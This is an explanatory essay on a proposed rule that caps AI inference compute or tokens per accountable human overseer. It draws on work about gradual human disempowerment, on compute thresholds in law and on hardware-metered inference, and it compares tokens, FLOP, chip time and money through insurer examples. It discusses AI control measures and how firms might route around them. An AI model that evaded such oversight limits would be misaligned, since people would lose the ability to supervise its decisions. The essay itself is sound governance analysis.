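# Capping AI inference compute or tokens per human overseer as a limit on AI decision-making

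## What a cap on inference per overseer is meant to do

A cap on inference per overseer would limit how much artificial intelligence (AI) an organisation may run, measured in computing power or units of text, for each person who answers for what that AI does. The aim is to keep the number of decisions AI makes in some proportion to the number of people responsible for them. Decisions are hard to count from outside a firm, but computing is easier to count because cloud companies charge for it. The rule would therefore limit computing and rely on that to limit decisions.

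No law in force or published proposal appears to include a cap on AI inference per human overseer. The idea borrows from laws that impose duties based on the computing power used to build AI models, and from a proposal to ration the computing power used to run them.

### Terms

The AI discussed here is mostly large language models, which are programs that read and write text. They process text in tokens, each usually a word or part of one, and providers bill customers by the token. Inference means running a model to get an output, once training has built the model from data. Both training and inference consist of arithmetic, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single additions or multiplications. FLOP/s is the rate per second. People write large totals as powers of ten, such as 10^25, which is a one followed by 25 zeros. Inference compute is the total number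 of these operations, or the chip time, used to run models.

Many firms use language models as agents, meaning that the model runs inside a software loop. The model chooses an action, such as looking up a customer's policy, the software carries it out, and the model reads the result and chooses again. A single job for a customer may therefore involve many runs of the model.

For the purposes of a cap, an AI-made decision is an AI output that a person or a computer system acts on before anyone has judged that particular case. If an insurance company's model reads and approves a claim for a broken windscreen, and the payment system then sends the money, the decision is AI-made. If the model only drafts a recommendation, and a claims handler reads the file, agrees and pays, the handler made the decision. But if the handler approves four hundred recommendations in a morning without opening the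 files, those decisions count as AI-made because nobody judged the cases, even though the firm's records would show a human approval for each one. The definition applies regardless of size, so refusing to cover a cancer treatment counts as one decision, as does paying for a windscreen.

An accountable overseer is a named person who answers for what a set of AI systems does. The allowance is the inference compute or the number of tokens the rule permits per overseer in a given period.

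### The worry about handing over decisions

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes people losing influence over the economy, culture and the state bit by bit as AI takes over work and decisions. The paper argues that this can happen even if every AI system does what its owner asks. Most accounts of catastrophic AI risk instead describe a sudden event, in which a system with goals its makers never intended escapes control, or someone uses a system to cause great harm.

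The argument starts from why these institutions serve people tolerably well today. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on people. Firms need workers and customers with wages to spend, and states need taxpayers, so neither can drift very far from what people will put up with. Kulveit and colleagues think we underestimate how much this dependence matters because nobody has ever seen an economy without it. They point out that labour's share of US national income has stayed near 60% for over a century. If AI replaces most of that labour, workers will no longer receive most of the income, and deliberate steering will weaken too, because a strike has little force against a firm that can run without the strikers.

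Firms hand decisions over to AI because their competitors do, and each step makes sense to the firm that takes it. A firm that insists on close human oversight will be slower and more expensive than one that lets AI choose suppliers and set prices, and Kulveit and colleagues expect it to lose. They distinguish a milder outcome, in which people stay rich but have less and less say over where resources go, from a severe one, in which people can no longer secure basic needs.

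They also write, drawing on the AI researcher Paul Christiano, that AI work will probably be too fast, large and complex for humans to supervise. This is the point that a cap per overseer addresses most directly. It would limit how much AI activity each responsible person has to follow, whereas an ordinary oversight rule only requires that a responsible person exist.

To detect the gradual loss of human influence, Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring, among other things, the fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI systems and the scale of AI spending that no human supervises. Both measures would be more informative than a token count but much harder to collect, since someone would have to judge which decisions are major and whether AI or a director made them. A token count needs no such judgement, but it treats the inference behind a merger the same as the inference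 behind a windscreen.

How serious this worry is depends on how much work AI will come to do well. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and people moved on to others. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete across nearly all mental work, which would leave people fewer tasks to move to. Readers who expect AI to remain good at some jobs and poor at many will think the danger is remote and see little reason to ration inference because of it.

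Even if its forecast is right, the paper concludes that rules requiring human oversight of critical decisions, or limiting AI's autonomy in particular fields, will mostly be stopgaps, though perhaps useful ones. The more value such limits give up, the harder firms will work to get round them. If only some countries adopt them, economic power may shift to the countries that do not. A cap per overseer would have both problems, and it would constrain the firms with the most to gain from delegating the most.

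### Thresholds for training compute

Lawmakers already use computing power as a trigger in AI law, but only the computing power used in training. *Article 51* of the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The Act classifies such a model as having systemic risk, which brings extra obligations. The European Commission can amend the threshold as technology changes, but as of April 2026 it had not committed to an update, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

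In the United States the figure is ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP. President Biden's executive order on AI required companies to report on models above that threshold, but his successor's administration has since revoked it. California, New York and Illinois all use the same threshold to define a "frontier model", according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The Illinois act, SB 315, also reserves its heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the other two states as following the same pattern. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that New York's law also requires more than $100 million in compute costs, a condition that the other two law firms' notes do not mention. The FRONTIER Act, a US House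 bill of July 2026, would cover only developers who train models above 10^26 FLOP, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

Crossing one of these thresholds triggers reporting or review, whereas a cap would forbid going further. Under California's statute, which AGORA reproduces in an unofficial copy, *California SB 53* (2025), every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. It must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Illinois also requires independent audits, and is the first state to do so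 by Skadden's account. Its framework duty starts on 1 January 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. A company may still train a model with 10^27 operations in all three states.

*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) gives the main reason for basing limits on compute. For years, models gained abilities fairly predictably as developers used more computing power to train them, so a threshold in FLOP picked out the few systems most likely to be dangerous and left everyone else alone. Ord adds that researchers have argued fiercely over how good a proxy compute is, and that regulators have used it for lack of a better one.

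Counting operations also has administrative advantages. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions in SB 53 every year and consider whether a developer can tell before training starts that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A count of operations does reasonably well on all three. A test of what the finished model can do would come later, and its results would be more open to dispute.

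Most of these administrative advantages would carry over to a cap on inference. A firm can budget its tokens ahead of time, the calculation is simple, and outsiders can check a cloud provider's records, at least when the firm rents its computing. Ord's main reason does not automatically carry over. Regulators had years of evidence that training compute correlated with capability. A cap per overseer needs evidence that inference correlates with the number of decisions AI makes, and the success of training thresholds does not provide it.

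### Proposals that come near

The closest proposal to a cap on running AI is in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, published with the Future of Life Institute in 2025. He proposes hard legal limits of 10^27 FLOP on the total computation that goes into any model output and 10^20 FLOP/s on the rate at which a system produces outputs. He would also require reporting from 10^25 FLOP in total or 10^18 FLOP/s. He estimates that the reporting rate corresponds very roughly to a cluster of 1,000 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip. On the same conversion, the rate cap would correspond to about 100,000 H100s.

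Aguirre also describes a way to enforce limits through hardware. AI chips can include security hardware that ties them to particular software, much as a phone accepts only approved updates. A "governor", by default the company that sells the chips, could then license a user to perform only a certain amount of inference, measured in time, FLOP or possibly tokens. When that amount runs out, the user needs new permission. If each licence covers a small amount, the governor can switch a model off by not renewing the licence. Aguirre calls this metered inference. It is the part of his plan that would be easiest to adapt to a cap per overseer, because the hardware would stop the inference once the allowance ran out.

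Aguirre's aim, however, is to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability and that, he argues, nobody could control. His rate limit therefore applies to each AI system, regardless of how many people oversee it. An insurer could have AI handle every claim, with one overseer for the whole company, and use far fewer than 100,000 chips. A laboratory with thousands of attentive supervisors would still break the law if it ran a single system above 10^20 FLOP/s. To adapt his metering to a cap per overseer, the governor would have to know how many accountable people each customer employs, which chips can't measure.

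Aguirre admits that a compute limit is a blunt tool, because it uses compute as a proxy for capability and capability as a proxy for risk. A cap per overseer similarly uses inference as a proxy for the number of AI decisions, and that number as a proxy for the loss of human influence that worries Kulveit and colleagues. Either proxy can fail even if the other holds.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveys the EU AI Act's compute threshold, the revoked US order and Britain's non-statutory code of practice, and finds that none of them addresses inference. The survey leaves out US state laws, but California's SB 53 has the same gap. It counts the compute used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, but not the compute used to serve users. Ansari considers the gap serious because a model's abilities increasingly depend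 on how people deploy it, including through longer reasoning, agent software and the compression of strong models to fit on consumer hardware. The paper also rates twenty mechanisms for governing models in use, several of which would be needed to enforce a limit tied to the number of human overseers.

Some rules address inference without setting a threshold for it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires developers to account for inference compute, as Ord notes, and California's large developers must send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own frontier models internally. Both duties apply to developers and concern how dangerous a model is, so they do not cover a firm that only uses a model, however heavily.

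### Inference as a substitute for training

Ord has a separate reason for monitoring inference, which is its effect on capability. Models can do better on hard problems with more computation, by reasoning at greater length or making many attempts, so a developer can make up for a smaller training run with more inference afterwards. His example is a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, well under every threshold in force, that uses 10,000 times more inference and performs like a model trained with 10^27 FLOP.

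The example relies on a rule of thumb from *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), an earlier version of the argument, that each tenfold increase in inference is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in training. A 10,000-fold increase in inference is four tenfold increases, so it is worth about 2.8 tenfold increases in training, which takes 10^24 close to 10^27. The rule holds only within limits. Existing techniques often reach a plateau beyond which more computation adds nothing, although in Ord's example, OpenAI's o3 model could already make use of 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model.

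In the earlier version, Ord objects to legislators adding inference to the training thresholds. Present laws regulate dangerous objects, he argues, but a threshold that counted inference would depend on what a user does with the object, and he thinks such a rule would be harder to run. A cap per overseer has this difficulty by design, because it regulates only use.

The two reasons for monitoring inference concern opposite patterns of use. Ord's case involves a great deal of computation on a few tasks, while Kulveit and colleagues worry about AI taking over decisions in bulk, and a firm that wanted to delegate in bulk cheaply would spend very little on each decision. Ord points out that if developers raise the inference per task a hundredfold, the same chips can serve only 1% as many tasks. The effect of a cap depends on this trade-off between inference per task and the number of tasks.

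### From tokens to decisions

Any limit of this type rests on a simple identity:

decisions = inference used ÷ inference per decision

By definition, the number of AI-made decisions per overseer equals inference per overseer divided by inference per decision, meaning the tokens or operations spent on each decision. A cap on inference per overseer could therefore limit decisions, but setting it requires some idea of how much inference each decision uses. Similarly, a transport authority could limit a fleet's mileage by rationing its fuel, but it would need some idea of how much fuel the vehicles use per kilometre.

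In an example with invented figures, an insurer has 200 accountable overseers, and the rule allows each of them 10 million tokens per working day, or 2 billion for the firm. The table shows what this allowance permits at four levels of token use per decision. The last column gives the time an overseer would have to review each decision afterwards if they spent an eight-hour day on nothing else.

| Tokens per decision | Decisions per overseer per day | Decisions in the whole firm per day | Time to review each one |
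|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 2,000,000 | 2.9 seconds |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 200,000 | 29 seconds |
| 100,000 | 100 | 20,000 | 4.8 minutes |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 2,000 | 48 minutes |

The allowance is the same in every row, but an overseer could read each case properly in the bottom row and would have no hope of doing so in the top row. An inspector who knows the inference used per decision only to within a factor of ten can estimate the number of decisions only to within a factor of ten, even if the meter records total inference exactly.

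A cap limits the number of decisions only if there is also a minimum number of tokens each decision can take. The 10 million tokens hold an overseer's systems to 1,000 decisions a day only if every decision takes at least 10,000 tokens. If the insurer finds a way to settle simple claims with 500 tokens each, each overseer's systems can settle 20,000 a day without exceeding the cap.

Tokens spent on work that involves no AI-made decision can also inflate an estimate of how many decisions the firm makes. Suppose the insurer spends half of its 2 billion daily tokens on drafting letters that staff read and correct before posting. Only 1 billion tokens then go on decisions, so at 10,000 tokens each the firm makes 100,000 decisions a day, not the 200,000 that the total would suggest. Unless the firm counts tokens for each use separately, the tokens per decision that a regulator calculates will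 change whenever the mix of work changes.

The number of overseers is the only term in the ratio the firm controls openly. If the insurer wants 2.5 billion tokens a day, it has to name fifty more people who will answer for what the systems do. The rule should work this way if those fifty have the time and authority to stop anything.

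## Choosing the unit: operations, chip time, tokens or money

The insurer's hypothetical allowance was 10 million tokens per overseer per day, but a rule could equally set the limit in arithmetic operations, chip time or money. A firm can halve its use in one of these units while barely changing it in the others, because of how a model handles a call (one request and its response).

### One call to a model

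*Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of how many tokens the world's chips can produce, divides a call to a model into two stages. During prefill, the model reads all the input tokens in parallel and stores a set of numbers for each one in a memory called the key-value cache, so that it can refer back to them when processing later tokens. During decode, the model writes its output one token at a time, using the cache to produce each token and adding an entry for it.

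Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. These reasoning tokens take as much compute as any other output, and providers bill for them even if the customer never sees them. They can make up nearly all of the output. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), a study of benchmarks that ask models to express emotion in several languages, found that Grok-4-Fast used an average of 294.7 billed output tokens per Bangla item to produce 2.6 emojis. That is over 100 tokens per emoji, compared with 1.4 to 4.4 for the other seven systems.

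If a later call begins with the same text, the provider can reuse the stored numbers and skip the prefill for that text. Agents depend on this because each step usually resends the whole history with the latest result added. Cached tokens still take some compute, since every new token has to refer back to them. Providers also differ in what they cache. *Think or Remember* (2026) gives the example of an agent with a 16,000-token task in the cache. The agent writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning and a 100-token action, and the next call adds 500 tokens of input. A server that also caches the model's output has to process only the 500 new input tokens, while one that caches only prompts has to process 2,600 tokens for the same text if the reasoning stays in the history.

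### Operations per token

*Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026), which studies when to cut a model's reasoning short, gives a compact formula for the work behind one token:

operations per token ≈ 2 × active parameters + 4 × layers × heads × head size × context length

Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training. Each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which gives the factor of 2. The second term covers attention, the step in which the model compares the current token with all the earlier ones. The model does this in a series of layers, each containing several parallel heads, and the head size is the length of the list of numbers each head compares. For a given model, the first term is fixed, while the second grows in proportion to the number of tokens so far, known as the context length.

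"Active" matters because many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, which divides much of the network into blocks called experts and sends each token through only a few of them. *EvoRouter* (2026) counts as active the parameters that every token uses plus those of the experts selected in each layer, since the other experts do no matrix arithmetic. Kimi K2.6, the open-weight model in Epoch AI's estimate, has 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active, so it needs about 64 billion operations per token, not counting attention. An inspector who used the total parameter count would overestimate this figure by a factor of about 31.

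Working back from Epoch AI's timings, attention adds roughly a fifth to the compute needed to read each token of an input of ordinary length, 8,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, attention would take sixteen times as much compute per token, or about three times as much as everything else combined. Epoch AI estimates that the same chips could produce 20 billion output tokens per second if each request had 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, but only 500 million if the input were 128,000 tokens. Most of this fortyfold drop comes from having about fourteen times as many tokens to process per request. The rest, nearly a factor of three, comes from each token needing more compute.

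Regulators often leave attention out of their compute estimates. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends this for most training runs. Its simple estimate for Llama 3.1 405B came within about 6% of a detailed one. But only about 5% of that model's training involved very long texts, and according to the study, finer formulas become necessary if long sequences dominate. An AI agent that keeps a long insurance claim file in context for thirty steps is closer to the long-sequence case.

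### From operations to chip time

The same number of operations can take very different amounts of chip time, partly because of the number format. A model's parameters can take up 16 bits each, or its operator can round them to 8 or 4 bits with some loss of accuracy. Rounding doesn't change the operation count, but chips typically run 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit, according to Erben and colleagues. A limit in FLOP therefore counts a 4-bit multiplication the same as a 16-bit one unless the rule weights each format separately.

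The other reason is that a chip has to fetch the parameters from memory before it can do the arithmetic, and the fetching is often slower. *The qs Inequality* (2026), which examines mixture-of-experts models, calculates the time per token as the longer of the arithmetic time and the memory time, plus any delay from communication between chips. In Epoch AI's example, Kimi K2.6 takes up 500 gigabytes in 4-bit format, and a rack of 72 Nvidia chips needs about 0.9 milliseconds to load it for each output token, however many customers it is serving.

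Providers therefore process many requests together, called batching, so that one load of the parameters serves all of them. In Epoch AI's example, a rack gains from adding requests up to about 870 at once. *Token-as-a-Utility* (2026), a proposal for metering inference like electricity, calculated that the relative cost of an output token on one card falls from 284.8 with a single request to 12.65 with 70, a factor of 22.5. The calculation uses published specifications, and the factor ranged from about 10 to 48 as the settings changed. A customer's token count would be the same whatever the batch size.

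### Four units compared

| Unit | What it measures | Who can read it | What distorts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP | Arithmetic done | Anyone who knows the token counts and the model's active parameters | Number formats, long contexts, undisclosed designs |
| Chip-hours | Time that hardware is reserved or busy | The cloud provider, or the owner of the chips | Utilisation, chip generation, sharing between customers |
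| Tokens | Text that the model reads and writes | Provider and customer | Tokenizer, language, model size, caching |
| Money | What the customer pays | Customer, provider and auditors | Margins, discounts, flat subscriptions |

No meter measures FLOP directly, but Erben and colleagues describe two ways to estimate it for training. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the running time and the utilisation (the share of peak speed the chips achieve, typically 20% to 60% in training). The parameter method multiplies operations per token by the number of tokens. The two estimates usually agree and differ by at most a factor of two. They recommend the hardware method for regulation because it is simple, works for any training technique and reveals less about a developer's secrets. The EU's guidelines accept either method if the estimate falls within a 30% margin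 of error, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

Neither method is easy to apply to an insurer that buys tokens from a provider. Its claims are processed on chips that also handle other customers' requests, and Erben and colleagues note that current tools cannot measure utilisation separately for processes running on the same chip. The parameter method requires the active parameter count, which companies with closed models do not generally publish. The provider would have to do the calculation and certify it.

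Tokens are easier to count but less uniform than they look. Each model family has its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, and *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) found that the word "antidisestablishmentarianism" takes between four and nine tokens depending on the tokenizer. *Token-as-a-Utility* found that token counts for identical text varied across tokenizers by a factor of only 1.22 in English and 1.09 to 1.21 in programming languages, but by more than five in Tamil and Khmer. Tamil needed 7.65 times as many tokens as English for the same content with Llama 3's tokenizer, and 1.47 times as many with Gemma 3's. An insurer with many Tamil-speaking customers could therefore use up its allowance several times faster than a competitor, or remove most of the difference by changing models. Counts can vary even within one model, because the same string can be cut in more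 than one way. *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (2025) describes two users who receive identical translations and pay different amounts.

Token counts also don't reflect the size of the model. A model with 3.2 billion active parameters does about a tenth of the arithmetic per token that Kimi K2.6 does, but a token from either counts the same. Within a single model, tokens can track computation closely. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* measured the overhead of interrupting a model to check its answer so far at 45% to 85% in tokens and 43% to 83% in FLOP.

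Money has the advantage that every firm already keeps accounts. But prices include a profit margin that varies by seller. Kimi K2.6 cost $4 per million output tokens in May 2026, and GPT-5.5 cost 7.5 times as much. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI earns a gross margin of about 50% while Kimi's maker sells close to cost. If so, a dollar spent on GPT-5.5 buys about half the computing that it would at cost. Large customers also negotiate discounts, and a flat subscription costs the same whether staff use it once or all day.

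### What a token total includes

A token total can depend heavily on which tokens are counted, as an MIT laboratory's records show. *Autonomous Quantum Measurement with Agentic AI* (Rha, Chotrattanapituk and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that plans and runs electrical measurements on exotic materials at low temperatures, interprets the results and chooses the next measurement. The paper reports that the project used about 2.75 billion tokens. Cached input made up 97.5% of the tokens, uncached input 2.3% and output 0.2%. The more detailed figures of 2.753 billion cached tokens, 64.78 million uncached and 7 million output add up to about 2.82 billion. The percentages fit this larger total, so the 2.75 billion appears to be the cached input alone.

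Leaving out cached input reduces the total from 2.82 billion tokens to 72 million, a factor of 39. Counting only output reduces it to 7 million, a factor of about 400. The agents repeatedly reread the same instructions and measurement records, and each rereading added the whole context to the count again. Rha and colleagues warn against treating the figures as counts of separate reasoning steps or as a measure of the experiments' efficiency. The figures cover software development as well as the experiments.

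Comparisons between projects can go wrong in the same way. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris et al., 2026), a paper on tools for reading long agent transcripts, describes a machine-learning research run that generated almost 13 million tokens. The MIT total is more than 200 times larger, but if "generated" refers only to output, the research run produced nearly twice as much of it. Agents that the main agent delegated work to produced 89% of the run's tokens, so a meter on the main agent alone would have missed them.

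*Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts tokens into five classes: input, reasoning, messages between agents, material fetched from documents or tools, and final output. A bill can count a message between agents twice, as output for the sender and input for the receiver, so a firm may use more of its allowance by splitting a job among five agents than by giving it to one. The paper also calls the token a unit of account that objectively measures task complexity. The MIT figures make this hard to accept for raw token totals.

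### Weighting tokens

A rule could deal with some of this by giving each class of token a weight. Providers already supply the necessary breakdown. Ansari notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS separate cached and reasoning tokens in their usage figures.

Weights based on operations would count an uncached input token and an output token about equally, because both pass through the same parameters, and would count a cached token at close to zero. They could also scale with model size, so that a token from a model with a tenth of the active parameters counted a tenth as much. The regulator would need figures that developers of closed models keep private.

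Price-based weights can be set without confidential information, because providers publish their price lists. They also reflect memory traffic, which an operation count leaves out and which makes output tokens expensive. In one set of price lists cited in *Token-as-a-Utility*, output tokens cost four to eight times as much as input tokens. But the weights change whenever a provider changes its prices for commercial reasons.

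If uncached input counts as 1, cached input as 0.1 and output as 4 (invented weights, in the style of a price list), the MIT project's 2.82 billion tokens become about 368 million, three quarters of them still from cached input. With operation-based weights, the total would be nearer 72 million. The choice of weights affects how firms build their agents. If cached tokens count in full, every extra step uses a lot of the allowance, and a firm running short will drop steps, including those in which the agent checks its own work. If they count for nothing, the firm can attach a long manual to every call without using any more of its allowance, although the chips still have to compute attention over it.

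### Limits on the rate and on the total

A limit can apply to the total over a period or to the rate at any moment. Aguirre proposes ceilings of both kinds, and Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* explain how to count towards them. The count starts with what he calls the compute causal graph, which contains every computation that could have changed a given output. This includes running the model, training it, preparing its data and running any other AI system whose output went into it, but the graph stops wherever a person made a significant change to the input. Output Compute is the sum of the computation in the graph. The Inference Compute Rate is the computation used to produce the next output divided by the time since the last one, which for a model in steady use is about the speed of the cluster that runs it. Keep the Future Human proposes that reporting begin with good-faith quarterly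 estimates and later move to cryptographic proof attached to each output.

Output Compute would not work as the unit for a cap per overseer, because it includes training compute and a cap needs to count only what is used afterwards. If a model took 10^25 FLOP to train, every windscreen claim would count as about 10^25 FLOP, and the roughly 10^15 FLOP spent on the claim itself would make no noticeable difference. A cap could still use the same method of tracing compute backwards from the output, which captures the work of every agent that contributed to a decision. It could also end the trace where a person intervened, which fits the definition of an AI-made decision.

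A limit on total use restricts how much work an organisation gives to AI over a day or a month, but allows all of it to happen in ten minutes. A rate limit restricts how much can go wrong before someone notices. If a faulty update made the insurer's system reject valid claims, a rate limit would give its overseers time to stop it. But a rate limit alone lets the systems run all night. Ten million tokens spread over an eight-hour day is about 350 per second, and a system that kept up that rate around the clock would use 30 million. A rate limit is also most restrictive after a storm, when many claims arrive together, while a monthly total would leave room for the peak.

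Aguirre's rate ceiling of 10^20 FLOP/s would be too high for this purpose, since the insurer's 2 billion tokens a day, at 64 billion operations each, average only about 1.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s. A rate limit for overseers would have to depend on how quickly a person can notice a fault and stop the system.

### One claim in all four units

Suppose the insurer's agent settles a windscreen claim in four calls to a model the size of Kimi K2.6. The figures for the claim are invented, apart from the published output price. The first call reads 6,500 tokens of instructions, policy and claim form. Each later call adds 500 tokens of new material and rereads everything before it from the cache. Each call writes 250 tokens, including reasoning. In total, the claim uses 8,000 tokens of uncached input, 22,500 of cached input and 1,000 of output.

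| Unit | The claim | What could change the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 31,500, or 9,000 without cached input | Counting output alone gives 1,000 |
| FLOP | About 7.5 × 10^14 | A model a tenth the size needs about a tenth |
| Chip time | About 0.18 chip-seconds, or 0.00005 chip-hours | Ten times as much at a tenth of the throughput |
| Money | About 1.4 cents | About 11 cents at 7.5 times the price |

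The FLOP figure is 9,000 tokens at 64 billion operations each, plus about a third for attention. The chip time uses Epoch AI's estimate that a rack of 72 chips, at realistic efficiency, produces about 400,000 output tokens per second for requests of about this size. The cost figure assumes $1 per million tokens of uncached input, 10 cents for cached input and Kimi K2.6's $4 for output. An inspector who multiplied the chip time by the chips' rated speed would get 1.8 × 10^15 FLOP, more than double the true count, because the chips spend much of their time running below that speed.

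Under the allowance of 10 million tokens, an overseer's systems could settle 317 such claims a day if every token counted, 1,111 if cached input did not count, and 10,000 if only output counted. The clause that defines which tokens count therefore matters as much as the size of the allowance.

The most suitable measure for the allowance is uncached input tokens plus output tokens, with a small weight for cached input. This total roughly tracks how much new material the AI handles, and switching to a smaller model would not let the insurer process more tokens. Under a FLOP limit, by contrast, the insurer could settle about ten times as many claims by using a model a tenth the size. How closely token counts track the number of decisions is a separate problem. The rule would also need one reference tokenizer, or a correction for each language, so that Tamil claims did not use more of the allowance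 than English ones.

FLOP suits rules about what a model can do, like the training thresholds and Aguirre's ceilings, because it allows comparison between models of different sizes. Chip-hours suit a firm that owns its chips or rents them whole, since there may be no token bill to inspect. Multiplying chip-hours by the chips' peak speed gives an upper bound on the arithmetic the firm could have done. Money suits a threshold for deciding which firms to inspect. If a firm crosses that threshold only because its provider raised prices, an inspector loses an afternoon, whereas under a spending cap the same price rise would force the insurer to stop processing claims.

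## How much inference one decision takes

The number of tokens per decision ranges from zero for a credit score to more than a million for a single board game move.

### Mass decisions by small classifiers

A classifier is a model that puts each case into a category or gives it a score. Banks use classifiers to score loan applications, card companies use them to stop suspicious payments, and social networks use them to remove posts. Most classifiers are far smaller than the language models behind chatbots, and many don't process text, so they have no token count.

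Credit scoring, fraud checks and text classification can take little computation, as some assumed sizes show. A simple credit score multiplies 20 facts about the applicant by 20 weights and adds the results, which takes about 40 operations. A fraud check might run a payment through 500 decision trees with up to six yes-or-no tests in each, or up to 3,000 comparisons. A text classifier with 100 million parameters needs about 4 × 10^10 operations to read a 200-token post, at two per parameter per token. The insurer's windscreen claim takes about 7.5 × 10^14 operations, nearly 20,000 times as many as the post.

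On a model the size of Kimi K2.6, the insurer's allowance of 2 billion tokens a day comes to about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP. That is enough to moderate 3.2 billion posts, or to produce about 400 million credit scores for every person alive. A limit in FLOP would therefore not restrict these systems in practice. A limit in tokens would allow 10 million posts a day, or 50,000 for each overseer, who would have about half a second to look at each one. Credit scores and fraud checks would not count towards the token limit.

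A regulator who cares about decisions of this type has to count them directly, as the European Union already does for content moderation. Article 17 of its Digital Services Act (DSA) requires a hosting service that restricts someone's content or account to send that person a statement of reasons. The statement must describe the restriction, the facts and the legal or contractual ground for it, any use of automated means, and the ways to contest it. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), a paper on what the record of a decision has to preserve, calls this the most developed existing example of a per-decision record with prescribed content.

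Online platforms also send these statements to the European Commission's Transparency Database. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026), an audit of moderation during an election, lists separate fields for automated detection and automated decision, of which only the second would mark an AI-made decision.

The database's weakness is that platforms fill in the fields themselves. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive use of fully automated moderation in their own transparency reports but marked no action in the database as fully automated, according to *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025). The database's counts are therefore a poor guide to how much moderation is automated. A token meter would not depend on the platforms' labels, but it would register very little of this activity.

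### Single answers from a chatbot

A chatbot usually answers with one or a few model calls. Epoch AI's ordinary request uses 9,000 tokens (8,000 of input and 1,000 of output), and short questions use fewer. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* that agents working on coding tasks used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a typical chat about code and 3,500 times as many as a single-round reasoning problem. At those ratios, if an agent used 3.5 million tokens on a job, a chat would use about 2,900 and a single-round reasoning problem about 1,000.

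An allowance of 10 million tokens would then permit about 1,000 to 10,000 answers a day for each overseer, but many of these would not be decisions. When the insurer's chatbot tells a policyholder what time the office closes, it decides nothing about the policy. But if the policyholder asks whether the policy covers a flooded cellar, and drops the claim because the chatbot says no, the AI has made a decision. Each exchange might take 1,000 tokens.

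### Agents that write code

Bai and colleagues ran what they call the first systematic study of how many tokens agents use. They tested eight language models, including versions of Claude, GPT-5, Gemini and Kimi, in the same agent software. The agents worked on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs in published software, each with tests that show whether a fix works. Each model attempted each problem four times without human help, for 16,000 runs in all.

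Token use varied widely between problems. Averaged over runs and models, the problem that used the most tokens took about 7 million more than the one that used the fewest. Token use also varied between a model's attempts at the same problem. The largest of the four runs typically used about twice as many tokens as the smallest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. On the same problems, Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5.

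Using more tokens did not reliably lead to success. When Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs of each problem by cost, the success rate rose modestly from the cheapest run to the next, then levelled off. In the expensive runs, the agents repeatedly opened and edited the same files. Kimi-K2 used about 2 million more tokens on the 100 problems that all eight models failed than on the 230 that all of them solved, while GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 used less than half a million more. Bai and colleagues suggest that the models have no reliable way to recognise a hopeless task and stop. Models that used more tokens generally solved more problems, but Kimi-K2 used the most tokens and solved the fewest problems.

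Human estimates of difficulty predicted token use only weakly. Professional developers had estimated how long each repair would take them, and the rank correlation between those estimates and token use was 0.32 (1 would be perfect agreement). About 7% of the problems rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour, and about 11% of the problems rated at over an hour used fewer tokens than the average problem rated at under 15 minutes. So if a firm had spent 3 million tokens on a job, an inspector could not conclude from this that the job was big.

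The agents could not forecast their own token use well either. Bai and colleagues had each model inspect a problem and estimate the tokens it would need before attempting a repair. The correlation between estimated and actual use never exceeded 0.39, and every model's estimates were too low. A firm under a cap could set a monthly budget, but it would not know in advance how much of it a particular job would use.

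Much of this variation would matter less for a whole firm than for one job, because it averages out. Even if tokens per job varied so much that their standard deviation equaled their mean, the average over 4,000 jobs would typically be within about 2% of its long-run value. Differences between models do not average out. If the insurer switched from a model that behaved like GPT-5 to one that behaved like Kimi-K2, its tokens per job would rise permanently, with no change in the number of decisions.

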